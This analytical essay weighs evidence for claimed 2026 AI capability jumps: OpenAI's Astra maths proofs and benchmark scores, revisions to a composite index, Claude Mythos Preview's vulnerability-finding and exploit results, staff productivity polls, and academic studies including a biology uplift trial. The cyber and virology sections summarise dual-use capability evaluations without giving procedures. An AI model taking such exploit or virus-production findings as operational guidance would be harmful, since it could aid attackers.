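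His complaint about the missing denominator was right, but his other arguments vary in strength. He points to a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had not decided whether to call the model GPT-6 or GPT-5.7, and reasons that a company that had made a huge leap would have found the choice easy. OpenAI eventually chose GPT-6. By the same reasoning, that choice would be evidence of a leap, but a product name seems too easy to change to be evidence either way.

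The mathematician Elliot Glazer held a similar view but was less scornful. He suspected that Astra was not a step change beyond Sol, that OpenAI had worked hard on elicitation, and that Sol could have proved some of the results on the list. He thought the step changes in autonomous mathematics were Sol and the much older o3. Alpöge's result is consistent with this view but supports it only indirectly, because he tested a different model, Fable.

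Mowshowitz argues instead that if Fable can solve these problems, we should raise our estimate of Fable and leave our estimate of Astra alone. He is right about what Astra can do, and he agrees that Fable's success would make a large gap between the models less likely. He also distinguishes solving a problem someone has pointed to from finding solvable ones among many open problems. He thinks Astra could do the latter, much as Claude Mythos Preview could search a whole program for security flaws that weaker models recognised only when shown the right lines of code.

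The analogy is weaker for mathematics. OpenAI gave Astra a list of problems rather than having it search the literature for them. Astra solved some, and anyone could have given Fable the same list. A wide search still wastes money on failures, but a computer can check the proofs, so a person doesn't have to recognise the successes. The distinction therefore depends on each model's success rate across the whole list, which nobody had.

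Mowshowitz's other argument for a jump is that OpenAI probably attempted such problems because it had noticed a substantial improvement. But OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it regularly evaluates models on open problems during development, and it had found its May result this way, so it didn't need a special reason to try. Mowshowitz concluded that outsiders did not yet have enough information to say whether Astra was a step change, which seems to have been right in the first week of August. He also thought it would have been more responsible of OpenAI to run Sol on the same problems with a similar budget.

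### A rumour about the denominator

According to a blog post of 23 August, OpenAI had tried "something like 500 problems" to get its ten solutions. The post attributed this to "word on the math streets of SF". It was quoted on 2 September by theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mathstodon.

This is a second-hand claim from an anonymous source. It is consistent with what Brown had said, but so are figures of 50 and 2,000. If it were accurate, the success rate would be 2%. The whole exercise would have cost about $100,000, assuming that a failure used as much computing as a success and that OpenAI's $2,000 covered all ten proofs.

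Even a confirmed figure would not have settled the dispute about a step change without results for Sol or Fable on the same 500 problems.

### Astra's scores at release

In its launch table of 3 September, OpenAI reported scores of 97.6% for Astra, 87.8% for Fable 5 and 83.0% for Sol on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The first two match 40 and 36 correct answers out of 41, and the third is very close to 34 out of 41.

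If the test does have 41 problems, Astra solved only four more than Fable. Even if Astra solved every problem that Fable did plus those four, two equally good models would produce a split that lopsided one time in eight. The same calculation for Astra's lead of about six problems over Sol gives about one in 32. The scores therefore suggest that Astra is a real advance on Sol, but its lead over Fable remains in doubt.

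These scores can't show how large Astra's advance on Sol was, because Astra got almost every problem right. On the illustrative curve that converts scores into months of progress, 40 right answers put Astra 23 months ahead of Sol, but 39 would put it only 15 months ahead.

OpenAI also published two new results about prime numbers. For more than a decade, the best known result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this to 240, and Astra then helped reduce it to 186. Outsiders can rarely compare an AI's improvement with a recent human one, and here the AI's was nine times as large. But OpenAI again chose which success to publish, and there was no control run, so this is weaker evidence than Astra's later result on First Proof.

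Elsewhere in the table, Astra's gains over Sol were very uneven. Astra scored 64.6% to Sol's 22.4% on a test of scientific work at the command line, but only 60.3% to Sol's 59.9% on LifeSciBench. With tools, it scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, well below Fable 5's 63.8%. Anyone who had inferred a large general jump from the ten proofs would have expected more uniform results.

### One index, three versions

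Reports of Astra's general ability seemed to change within a week. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, publishes a composite score called the Intelligence Index. In a launch-day note that Willison quotes, the firm gave Astra and Sol 61, five points below Claude Fable 5.1. Six days later it reported Astra as six points above Sol and tied with Fable 5.1 for first place.

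The model had not improved in those six days. Artificial Analysis had changed the index twice.

| Date (September 2026) | Version | Astra | Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1.1 | 61.2 | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 4 points above Sol | – | First place |
| 9 | 4.3 | 53 | 47 | 53 |

In version 4.2, Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond because it was saturated. It added a test of long office projects and another of reading professional documents, and doubled the weight of private test material to 40%. In version 4.3, it replaced a banking test with one of business workflows and moved to a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Astra beat Sol by 19.2 percentage points on the new edition. Terminal-Bench has a weight of 10%, so if the index is a plain weighted average, it accounts for almost two of the six points.

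The first revision came out the day after Astra's launch, which could suggest that the tests were chosen after seeing the results to get a wanted answer. The timing has an innocent explanation, since Artificial Analysis had been preparing a larger revision for months and had held back changes to keep the index stable. Removing a saturated test and adding private ones was also sensible. The newer versions are probably better measures of the leading models, but they measure something different from the older ones, so a six-point gap on one version can't be compared directly with a gap of zero on another.

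Neither version of the index helps much with the dispute about mathematics. None of version 4.3's eleven components specifically tests mathematics, so Astra could have improved enormously at it and barely moved the index. The index is more relevant to claims that Astra was far ahead in general. On every version, an Anthropic model released earlier matched or beat it. Astra had a clearer advantage in efficiency, since on version 4.3 it matched Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task and with about a third as much text.

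### A stronger model within weeks

On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof resolving the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The problem had been out of reach in August. The proof shows that in three dimensions a solution to the equations can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the proof came from an internal model that OpenAI called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra".

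OpenAI wrote that it had tried this model on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others, so the list of attempted problems was unusually short and outsiders could name most of it in advance. OpenAI used groups of cooperating agents, with about 10,000 in the group that found the proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also reports that number of agents, and reports that six of the prize problems were still open at the time.

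The model, the amount of computing, and what OpenAI knew had all changed since Brown reported failure. The company began the effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. Like Alpöge a month before, it now had some reason to think that a solution could be found. Outside mathematicians had been doing unpublished work on the problem, and the announcement led to a bitter dispute about credit.

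For judging Astra, the episode mainly confirms that the August failures were a poor upper limit on what AI could do. OpenAI also described a "step change" in performance. It meant the newer internal model, though a reader that week could easily have thought it meant Astra.

### The October manuscripts

For its next release, OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems. It used one fixed procedure for most of them, and the average result took computing equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI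 just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a rough success rate of about 9%. The rate of full solutions is lower, because some of the results are only partial progress. OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, so the rate of success of any kind could be higher. OpenAI also chose the 4,000 problems, and a list with more neglected problems would give a higher figure.

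The release made up for some earlier vagueness. In September OpenAI had said that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, without naming them, and mathematicians complained that they could not check this. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that criticism and notes that OpenAI still withheld its prompts in October. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said that people should treat claims about single prompts as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the results. His objection concerns how much help the model had, which people cannot learn by checking the proofs.

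If OpenAI's account of the procedure is right, results like those from August no longer required a concerted elicitation effort by October, which weakens Glazer's suspicion that the August results depended on one. Marcus had wondered whether AI could solve only a small, special class of problems. That is harder to believe after October, because the manuscripts range from number theory to statistical physics. But the October results came from a later model, and Astra may have needed more help and had a narrower range.

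OpenAI published no results for either model on the same 4,000 problems, so it remained unclear whether Astra was far ahead of Sol. Results on a random sample would have been enough to tell. Out of 400 problems, a model with a 9% success rate would solve about 36 and one with a 2% rate about eight, and luck is unlikely to produce a difference that large.

Epoch AI had already begun to build a list for such comparisons. *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a fixed collection of open problems that can serve as a denominator for AI's contributions to mathematics. Epoch AI runs new models on each problem four times, and at the collection's launch in July it allowed up to a million output tokens per run. OpenAI seems to have used more in August. At Sol's September price of $20 per million output tokens, $200 buys ten million tokens, ten times Epoch AI's limit per run. A model could therefore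 fail on a problem in the standard test and still solve it for a developer with a larger budget. Epoch AI planned experiments with the techniques behind recent discoveries, which would help show how much this matters.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs the distribution of primes. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day a group of independent mathematicians reported that several proof-checking programs had accepted every step, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

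The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be just as impressive if OpenAI had tried Astra on hundreds of problems and picked ten that it solved. Mathematicians had named the hypothesis as their most important open problem long before anyone built a language model, and a slightly improved model would not prove it by luck, however many problems it tried. Terence Tao, one of the leading mathematicians of his generation, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

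The full proof was also a large advance on what OpenAI had published six weeks earlier. Those October manuscripts included a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which Jonathan Keating of Oxford had never expected to see proved in his lifetime. He called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking" in the Hindustan Times article *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*.

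The proof is less clear evidence of what a model can do alone. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps and, in his words, "far outpaced me". Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* adds that he was not yet an expert in the parts of the argument that Claude had worked out. The proof depended on both of them, so a different mathematician with the same model might have made no progress.

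The proof is most relevant to the claim, disputed in August, that Astra had put OpenAI far ahead in mathematics. Alpöge had already shown that Fable could solve half of Astra's list, and less than four months later he used a Claude model to prove a greater result than any of the ten. This doesn't show how Fable and Astra compared in August, because Anthropic's models had also improved since then. But an outsider who concluded from the ten proofs that only OpenAI had such a model would have been shown to be wrong within a day, and more clearly by November.

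## Evidence from use: Claude Mythos Preview and software vulnerabilities

Claims about a model's computer security skills are harder to judge than a computer-checked proof, because the evidence mixes benchmark scores, counts of software flaws, customers' reports and employees' impressions. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit such flaws. It gave its partners the model through Project Glasswing so that they could start securing important systems before similar models became widely available.

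Finding a software flaw and exploiting it are different skills. A model finds a flaw when it notices a mistake in a program's code that an attacker could use, and exploits the flaw when it turns that mistake into a working attack. An attacker needs both skills, but a defender can do a great deal just by finding flaws. The public evidence for a leap in ability is much stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them.

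### Exploiting known flaws

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into a cyber version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

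Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from two new exploitation benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, from simulated company networks built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and from an Anthropic test based on 405 cryptocurrency contracts exploited between 2020 and 2025. Mythos Preview scored 100% on the contracts, but the test allows a model eight attempts at each one. The original attacks were also public, so its training data may have included accounts of them.

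Anthropic's test on the Firefox browser produced the most widely quoted figures. Mythos Preview developed a full exploit in 72% of attempts, compared with 0.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.2% for Opus 4.7, according to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. The test left out some of the browser's defences. Nearly all the full exploits relied on the same two flaws, which Firefox's developers had since fixed, and Mythos Preview's rate fell to 4.4% when Anthropic removed them. The 72% is therefore a poor guide to how often the model could attack a real browser. It is still good evidence of an advance, because Opus 4.6 faced the same two flaws and almost never exploited them.

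The gap is smaller on a test by the security company Irregular that requires a model to complete a whole operation. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of runs and Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%, although Opus 4.8 came out almost two months later.

### An estimate of three weeks

*How good is Mythos?*, a post published on the blog Point Estimate a month before Epoch AI's analysis, estimated Mythos Preview's lead in cyber skills at 0.75 months, or about three weeks. Its estimate for GPT-5.5 was 1.36 months. The upper end of its range for Mythos Preview, 2.6 months, was below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval.

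The two analyses were partly about different models. Some testers had an early version of Mythos Preview, from partway through its development, while Anthropic's partners received a stronger version in April. Epoch AI found that the early version was very close to GPT-5.5. The May analysis relied on results from Microsoft, which had tested the early version, and from AISI, whose first results apparently came from it too. At that time no model had completed the harder of AISI's two simulated networks. The April version later did so in three of ten attempts, while every other model was still at zero. But three successes are not many. If Mythos Preview and an equally good model made ten attempts each and had three successes between them, there would be about a one in ten chance that all three were Mythos Preview's.

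Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps of AISI's easier network, but this was less of a breakthrough than it sounded. *How good is Mythos?* points out that Opus 4.6 had already reached step 28 in its best attempt. GPT-5.5 later finished the network in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview.

The choice of benchmarks also mattered. The May analysis did not use ExploitBench or ExploitGym, on which Mythos Preview did especially well. Its best evidence against a large jump came from CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. *How good is Mythos?* treats CyberGym as unsaturated. Epoch AI suspects that it is essentially saturated, because about 5% of the descriptions are too vague and the instructions do not make clear that a model must use the specific flaw described.

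How much progress a higher score represents depends heavily on the ceiling, the highest achievable score. Opus 4.6 scored 74% on CyberGym. If the ceiling were 85% instead of 100%, the step from 74% to 83.1% would represent about 3.4 times as much progress on the S-shaped curve that converts scores into capability. Nobody knows the real ceiling, but even one not much below 100% could make the scores understate an advance considerably.

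The two analyses also combined their benchmarks differently. *How good is Mythos?* estimated a lead on each benchmark and took the median. If a model's leads on five benchmarks are 0, 0, 1, 8 and 10 months, for example, the median is one month and the average is almost four. Using the median is a sensible way to limit the effect of one unusual result, but if scores on most of the benchmarks are close to the maximum, the median will mostly reflect those benchmarks. Epoch AI's method in effect gives more weight to benchmarks on which models score in the middle of the range.

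One objection in the May analysis applies to both estimates. The analysis dated other models from their public release but dated Mythos Preview, which had no public release, from its announcement. Each month the public waited for equivalent skills would take a month off the lead. According to the analysis, GPT-5.5 also cost only about a quarter or a fifth as much per token as Mythos Preview, so a customer with a fixed budget might have got more out of GPT-5.5 even where the two models' scores tied.

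Epoch AI's figure seems the better estimate for the model that Anthropic's partners used, because it covers the April version and includes harder tests. But the interval of 3 to 13 months is very wide and overlaps the one for GPT-5.5. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes recent jumps by both models. Exploitation skills probably advanced unusually fast in more than one model that spring, with Mythos Preview ahead.

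### More flaws on record

The evidence about finding flaws comes mainly from real software. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations had entered in a public register. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. These counts will probably rise further, because organisations often record a flaw some time after finding it.

This increase looks like the effect of a much better model, but more spending could also have produced it. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage credits to people looking for flaws with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI had a programme called Daybreak. Thousands of extra searches with an older model would also have found many flaws. The easiest flaws are usually found first, so finding 3.6 times as many would take more than 3.6 times the effort. That much extra effort seems quite possible with such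 a budget, especially at organisations that had done little AI scanning before.

Most people who report security flaws in curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, had no access to Mythos Preview. Yet Daniel Stenberg (2026), curl's founder and lead developer, writes in *curl up 2026 summary* that the project was receiving security reports at twice the rate of 2025 and four or five times that of 2024. The reports had also become much better, a change he dates to about March, before Anthropic's announcement. He attributes the increase largely to researchers who had learned to use AI well. Reports are not confirmed serious flaws, so these figures are not directly comparable with the count at the 21 organisations. But they suggest that the count would have risen considerably even without Mythos Preview.

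### Small models and known flaws

AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities, tested whether weaker models could have found the flaws that Anthropic showcased. Stanislav Fort describes the test in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. The company isolated the relevant code, added some context and asked eight small or inexpensive models to assess it. All eight, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, detected the main flaw, which was in the operating system FreeBSD. Only one fully worked out a subtler flaw that had survived for 27 years in another operating system, OpenBSD.

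A model that flags all code as vulnerable would also have passed the FreeBSD test. After a reader pointed this out, AISLE ran six of the models three times on the flawed code and three times on the repaired code. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code and in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. By Bayes' rule, such a report multiplies the odds that the code is flawed by only 1.5.

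A model that flags every flawed function and two-thirds of the sound ones would be nearly useless for searching a large program. If one function in a thousand had a serious flaw, the model would raise 666 false alarms for each real flaw. Ordinary code would probably cause fewer false alarms, because the repaired function still closely resembled the flawed one. Of the models tested, one made no mistakes on either version, while three reported a flaw in the repaired code every time.

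Fort acknowledges that the experiment does not show that small models can find and exploit such flaws unaided, but he argues that a good system around the model can choose where to look and filter out false alarms. In a discussion of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the sceptics' arguments, a critic of AISLE's test cites an experiment by the security company Semgrep. Even leading models missed the flaws when Semgrep reproduced Mythos Preview's conditions and gave no hints. This is evidence that the models in AISLE's test relied heavily on its hints, although a different set-up might have succeeded.

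AISLE's record with real software is more persuasive than its experiment. Between mid-2025 and April, it used a range of models to find more than 180 externally validated vulnerabilities in over 30 projects, including all 12 in one security release of the encryption library OpenSSL. This shows that models before Mythos Preview could find serious flaws in well-examined code when experts built the system. We can't tell from the record how much more the same system would have found with Mythos Preview.

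### What Mythos Preview found in curl

Curl is a hard test because many people and programs had already searched it for bugs. Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes, probably a dozen or more of them for vulnerabilities. Stenberg accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview, but after weeks of delay someone else ran the scan and sent him the report.

The report arrived on 6 May and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in 178,000 lines of code. After some hours of review, curl's security team agreed with one, which it rated as low severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement around the model was "primarily marketing", but said it might be a little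 better than earlier tools and might do much better on other code.

Epoch AI infers from the result that earlier AI tools had apparently already found everything Mythos Preview could have found. Later events make this doubtful. By late May, the curl project had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication, presumably including the one from Mythos Preview, and expected a total of about thirty for the year so far. By November the total for 2026 was 81, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Some of those may be in newer code, but it is hard to believe that most are. The May scan therefore probably missed dozens of flaws that people could find with AI.

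A single scan that somebody else ran is weak evidence of a model's upper limit. It is better evidence against a strong version of Anthropic's claim, in which anyone could point Mythos Preview at a program and get a long list of dangerous flaws. Stenberg's result also only partly supports Epoch AI's view that the model raises few false alarms. The model raised few among the ordinary bugs it reported in curl, but three of the five vulnerabilities it reported were false alarms.

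In November, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects reported 45 more vulnerabilities in curl. Stenberg doesn't think Anthropic discloses which model the service uses. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. They had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, so the 11% confirmation rate isn't directly comparable with May's rate of one in five. Counting the service's claims without waiting for the maintainers' review would have overstated the number of vulnerabilities ninefold.

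### Reports from partner companies

Epoch AI collected statements from several companies in Project Glasswing about their experience. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though it had not found entirely new kinds of flaw. Amazon's cloud business found it better than previous models and used it to strengthen some heavily tested code. Cloudflare, which protects websites, reported few false alarms. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that the leading models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

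These companies had received free credits and early access, and some sell security products, so they had reasons to be enthusiastic. But they also had information that outsiders lacked, and a software company gains little by exaggerating the number of flaws in its own product. Mozilla's remark about new kinds of flaw is probably reliable because it makes the story less impressive. It also matches what Stenberg has seen from AI tools in general.

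Palo Alto Networks' statement covers OpenAI's models as well as Mythos Preview, so it can't support a claim that one was far ahead of the other. Most of the statements share this limitation to some degree. They show that Mythos Preview was very useful, but few compare it with an earlier model at the same task, and none reports a controlled comparison with equal effort.

### What an equal budget would show

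Someone could test whether Mythos Preview was a large improvement in finding vulnerabilities by giving it and an older model the same code, software tools and budget, then having experts count the distinct flaws each found. The older model would get more attempts because it is cheaper. In the next table's invented example, a scan costs $5 with the stronger model and $1 with the weaker one.

| Type of flaw | Chance per scan, stronger model | Chance per scan, weaker model | Chance for $5, stronger model | Chance for $5, weaker model |
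|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 20% | 50% | 67% |
| Hard | 20% | 5% | 20% | 23% |
| Very hard | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 0.5% |

The stronger model does better per scan, but for the same money the weaker one finds more of the easy flaws and about as many of the hard ones. The expensive model is clearly worth its price only for very hard flaws. The two could therefore look equal in a total count from code full of easy flaws, but might not in a count from code like curl's. The budget should also include the hours people spend checking reports, because a cheap model with many false alarms may be more expensive overall. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage in discovery may come mainly from raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws are serious.

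According to Epoch AI, no benchmark measures how well models find vulnerabilities in source code and still separates the leading ones. The closest is a private Anthropic test in which a model has to find a flaw in open-source software and at least make the program crash. Mythos Preview succeeded 76.7% of the time, Opus 4.8 61.5% and Mythos 5 80%. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.8 is real but much smaller than the gap in the Firefox figures, and the test measures finding and exploiting flaws together.

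### A poll of Anthropic's staff

Anthropic's own employees had used Mythos Preview the most. The company asked technical staff how much more productive they were with the model than with no AI, and the geometric mean of their answers was about fourfold. Anthropic said it took this result seriously and that the result matched its own experience of the model.

130 people chose to answer the informal poll on Slack, the office messaging service. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card for Opus 4.7 and warned against treating quick reactions to such a question as reliable figures. Enthusiastic users were probably more likely to reply. Respondents had to pick from a set of options, and the question used a gain of 1.25 times as an example, which would have lowered the answers if it had any effect. The question also covered only people's core projects, and a person who works faster on those may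 still spend as many hours in meetings.

People also misjudge their own speed. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubts the fourfold figure partly because METR had found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. He still thinks the change between polls is informative. In February, Anthropic's researchers had put the average gain from Opus 4.6 at 2.5 times, but that was a different survey with only 16 respondents, so the comparison is rough.

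Follow-up interviews are a useful check on first impressions. In the first weeks of internal use, several employees credited Mythos Preview with a major independent research contribution. Anthropic investigated each case and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. In a separate survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and Anthropic suspected that even this count would fall after follow-up discussion.

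### From productivity to the pace of research

Even if the estimate of a fourfold productivity gain is accurate, AI research would speed up by less than that. Anthropic estimated that the gain it observed less than doubled the overall pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It added that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times as large, or roughly fortyfold.

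Ryan Greenblatt disputed this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He takes a fourfold gain to mean that the company would be equally happy if its staff had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including thinking and holding meetings. He assumes that about a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster staff would not speed up, and two-thirds from better methods. If the computing power for experiments stays the same, the pace of progress is

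pace = (2/3) × L^0.55 + 1/3

where L is the factor by which staff work faster. With L = 4, research on methods goes 2.14 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the pace takes an L of about 5.3, far below Anthropic's forty.

The exponent of 0.55 is Greenblatt's guess, and he considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. A lower exponent means a shortage of computing power holds research back more. The next table applies his formula with different exponents, including 0.25, which reproduces Anthropic's claim.

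| Exponent | Pace if staff work 1.55 times as fast | Pace if staff work 4 times as fast | Gain needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.08 | 1.28 | 39 times |
| 0.3 | 1.09 | 1.34 | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.18 | 1.76 | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 1.24 | 2.09 | 3.7 times |

The two sides could therefore agree about the poll and still disagree about what follows from it. Anthropic's position holds only if computing power is a tighter limit than Greenblatt assumes anywhere in his range. This is possible, since he accepts that the formula may fail for very large gains, but Anthropic did not publish the calculation behind its claim.

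Greenblatt also doubts the fourfold figure. He guesses that Mythos Preview made Anthropic's staff work about 1.55 times as fast, in his sense. The poll may have measured something else, such as how much longer people would need for their present tasks without AI. That figure can be much higher, because people take on extra tasks once AI makes them easier. METR (2026) therefore asks separately about speed and the value of the work in its survey of how people use AI.

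Counts of code raise the same difficulty. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026) models how faster coding affects a researcher's whole output:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here U is the overall gain, β is the share of time the researcher spent on coding before AI, g is the speed-up per hour of coding, and σ describes how well extra code can substitute for other work. Suppose coding took half of the researcher's time and AI makes it eight times as fast. If extra code cannot replace other work at all (σ = 0), the researcher's output rises by a factor of 1.8. If it can partly replace other work (σ = 0.5), the factor is 2.2, and if it is a very good substitute (σ = 2), the factor is 4.5. The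 same speed-up in coding can therefore support either a figure close to Greenblatt's guess or one above the poll's.

Anthropic's capability index is too imprecise to show who is right any time soon. In the comments on *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt puts the productivity gain from Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, at about 1.3 times. By his formula, going from 1.3 to 1.55 would speed up progress by about 7%, or roughly one extra point a year on the index. Going from 2.5, the figure from the February poll, to 4 would speed it up by about 23%, or three extra points a year. Both yearly gains are smaller than the interval around Mythos Preview's score, which is more than six points wide.

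## Academic studies that understate or overstate AI

Academic researchers usually have no AI model to sell, and their papers describe methods more fully than a launch post does. But papers take a long time to publish, so they often describe models that newer ones have overtaken, which can make AI look weaker than it is. Other papers make AI look stronger than it is by comparing it with a poor alternative.

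### How far the literature lags

*Frontier Lag* measured this delay with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The study searched a large database for papers on language models from January 2022 to the start of April 2026 and found 112,303 candidates. An AI model read the titles and abstracts and kept the 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task, such as diagnosis or legal research, and reported a numerical result.

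The researchers compared the index value of the strongest model each paper tested with that of the best public model at the time of the test. Across the 12,668 papers where this was possible, the median gap was 10.45 points. The best models improved by about 12.5 points a year over this period, so the typical paper's strongest model was about ten months behind. The gap also grew by about 4 points a year, so the models in papers improved only about two-thirds as fast as the best ones.

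The median gap of 10.45 points is a shaky measure of how outdated researchers' choices of model were, because only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text state when the tests took place. For the rest, the audit assumes the tests took place six months before publication. If the true delay were a year, the median would be 3.83 points. Among the 746 papers that state a date and tested a model with an index value, the median is 3.52 points, or a little over three months. It may be lower because researchers who state the date are also more careful to test a recent model, or because six months is too short an estimate for most papers.

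A reader of a new paper instead wants to know how the tested model compares with the best one available now. The audit's estimate with no assumed delay comes close to measuring this, because it compares nearly every paper's model with the best one on the day of publication. The median gap in that estimate is 14.84 points, or about 14 months of progress. The missing dates make it hard to say how much of the lag is the researchers' fault, but the typical paper is out of date when it appears.

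Medicine shows a similar lag on a simpler measure. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research 2023 to 2026* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 records and measured how old each study's newest named model was when the study appeared. The average age rose from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026. The median was 21 months in randomised trials, which normally provide the strongest medical evidence, and three months in preprints, which researchers post before peer review.

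Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame the choice of model more than the time that trials take. They found that 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer no longer updates, and that trials of families still in development lagged no more than other studies. This argument seems weak because there were only 22 such trials, and because a slow trial may well begin with a current model that its developer has stopped updating by the time the results appear, so that a delay is counted as a bad choice of model.

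### From one model to "AI"

A study of an old model misleads readers mainly when its conclusions go beyond that model. *Frontier Lag* estimates that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI or language models in general, and the odds of this rise by about 23% a year. A doctor who reads that "AI" fails at a kind of diagnosis may not realise that the researchers tested a cheap model from two years earlier.

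Few papers let a reader check how the researchers set up the model. Among papers on reasoning models, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts state whether reasoning was switched on. Among papers on models that can use tools, only 5.6% of full texts state whether the model was given them. These omissions matter because several small handicaps can combine into a large one. If each of nine settings reduced a model's performance by 10% and the effects multiplied, the model would retain 39% of it. Real settings interact, so this is an illustration rather than an estimate.

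The audit also probably missed about 40% of the relevant papers in the two topics where the researchers checked. The 52.5% figure depends on how people interpret an abstract, and would be 50.2% or 58.6% if the researchers had used only one of their two human coders. When a paper names only "ChatGPT", the audit treats the model as GPT-3.5. Taking the paper's date into account when labelling the model lowers the median gap to 9.01 points.

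Nobody reran the studies with better models, so the audit cannot show how many of their conclusions are wrong. The researchers expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested older models than papers with positive ones, but the difference was 0.29 points in the opposite direction, and its interval included zero. This is mild evidence against the idea that outdated models explain most of the negative findings.

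The lag also matters much less when the model succeeded than when it failed. If a 2023 model could summarise patients' records accurately, a 2026 model very probably can too. A failure by the 2023 model is weak evidence about the 2026 model, even if the study was flawless.

### A careful null result

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models of that generation could help beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups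 attempted five tasks that model the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

The researchers had registered their main measure in advance: how many participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, compared with five of the 76 without it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives these success rates:

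| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have helped somewhat, but it probably did not triple beginners' chance of success.

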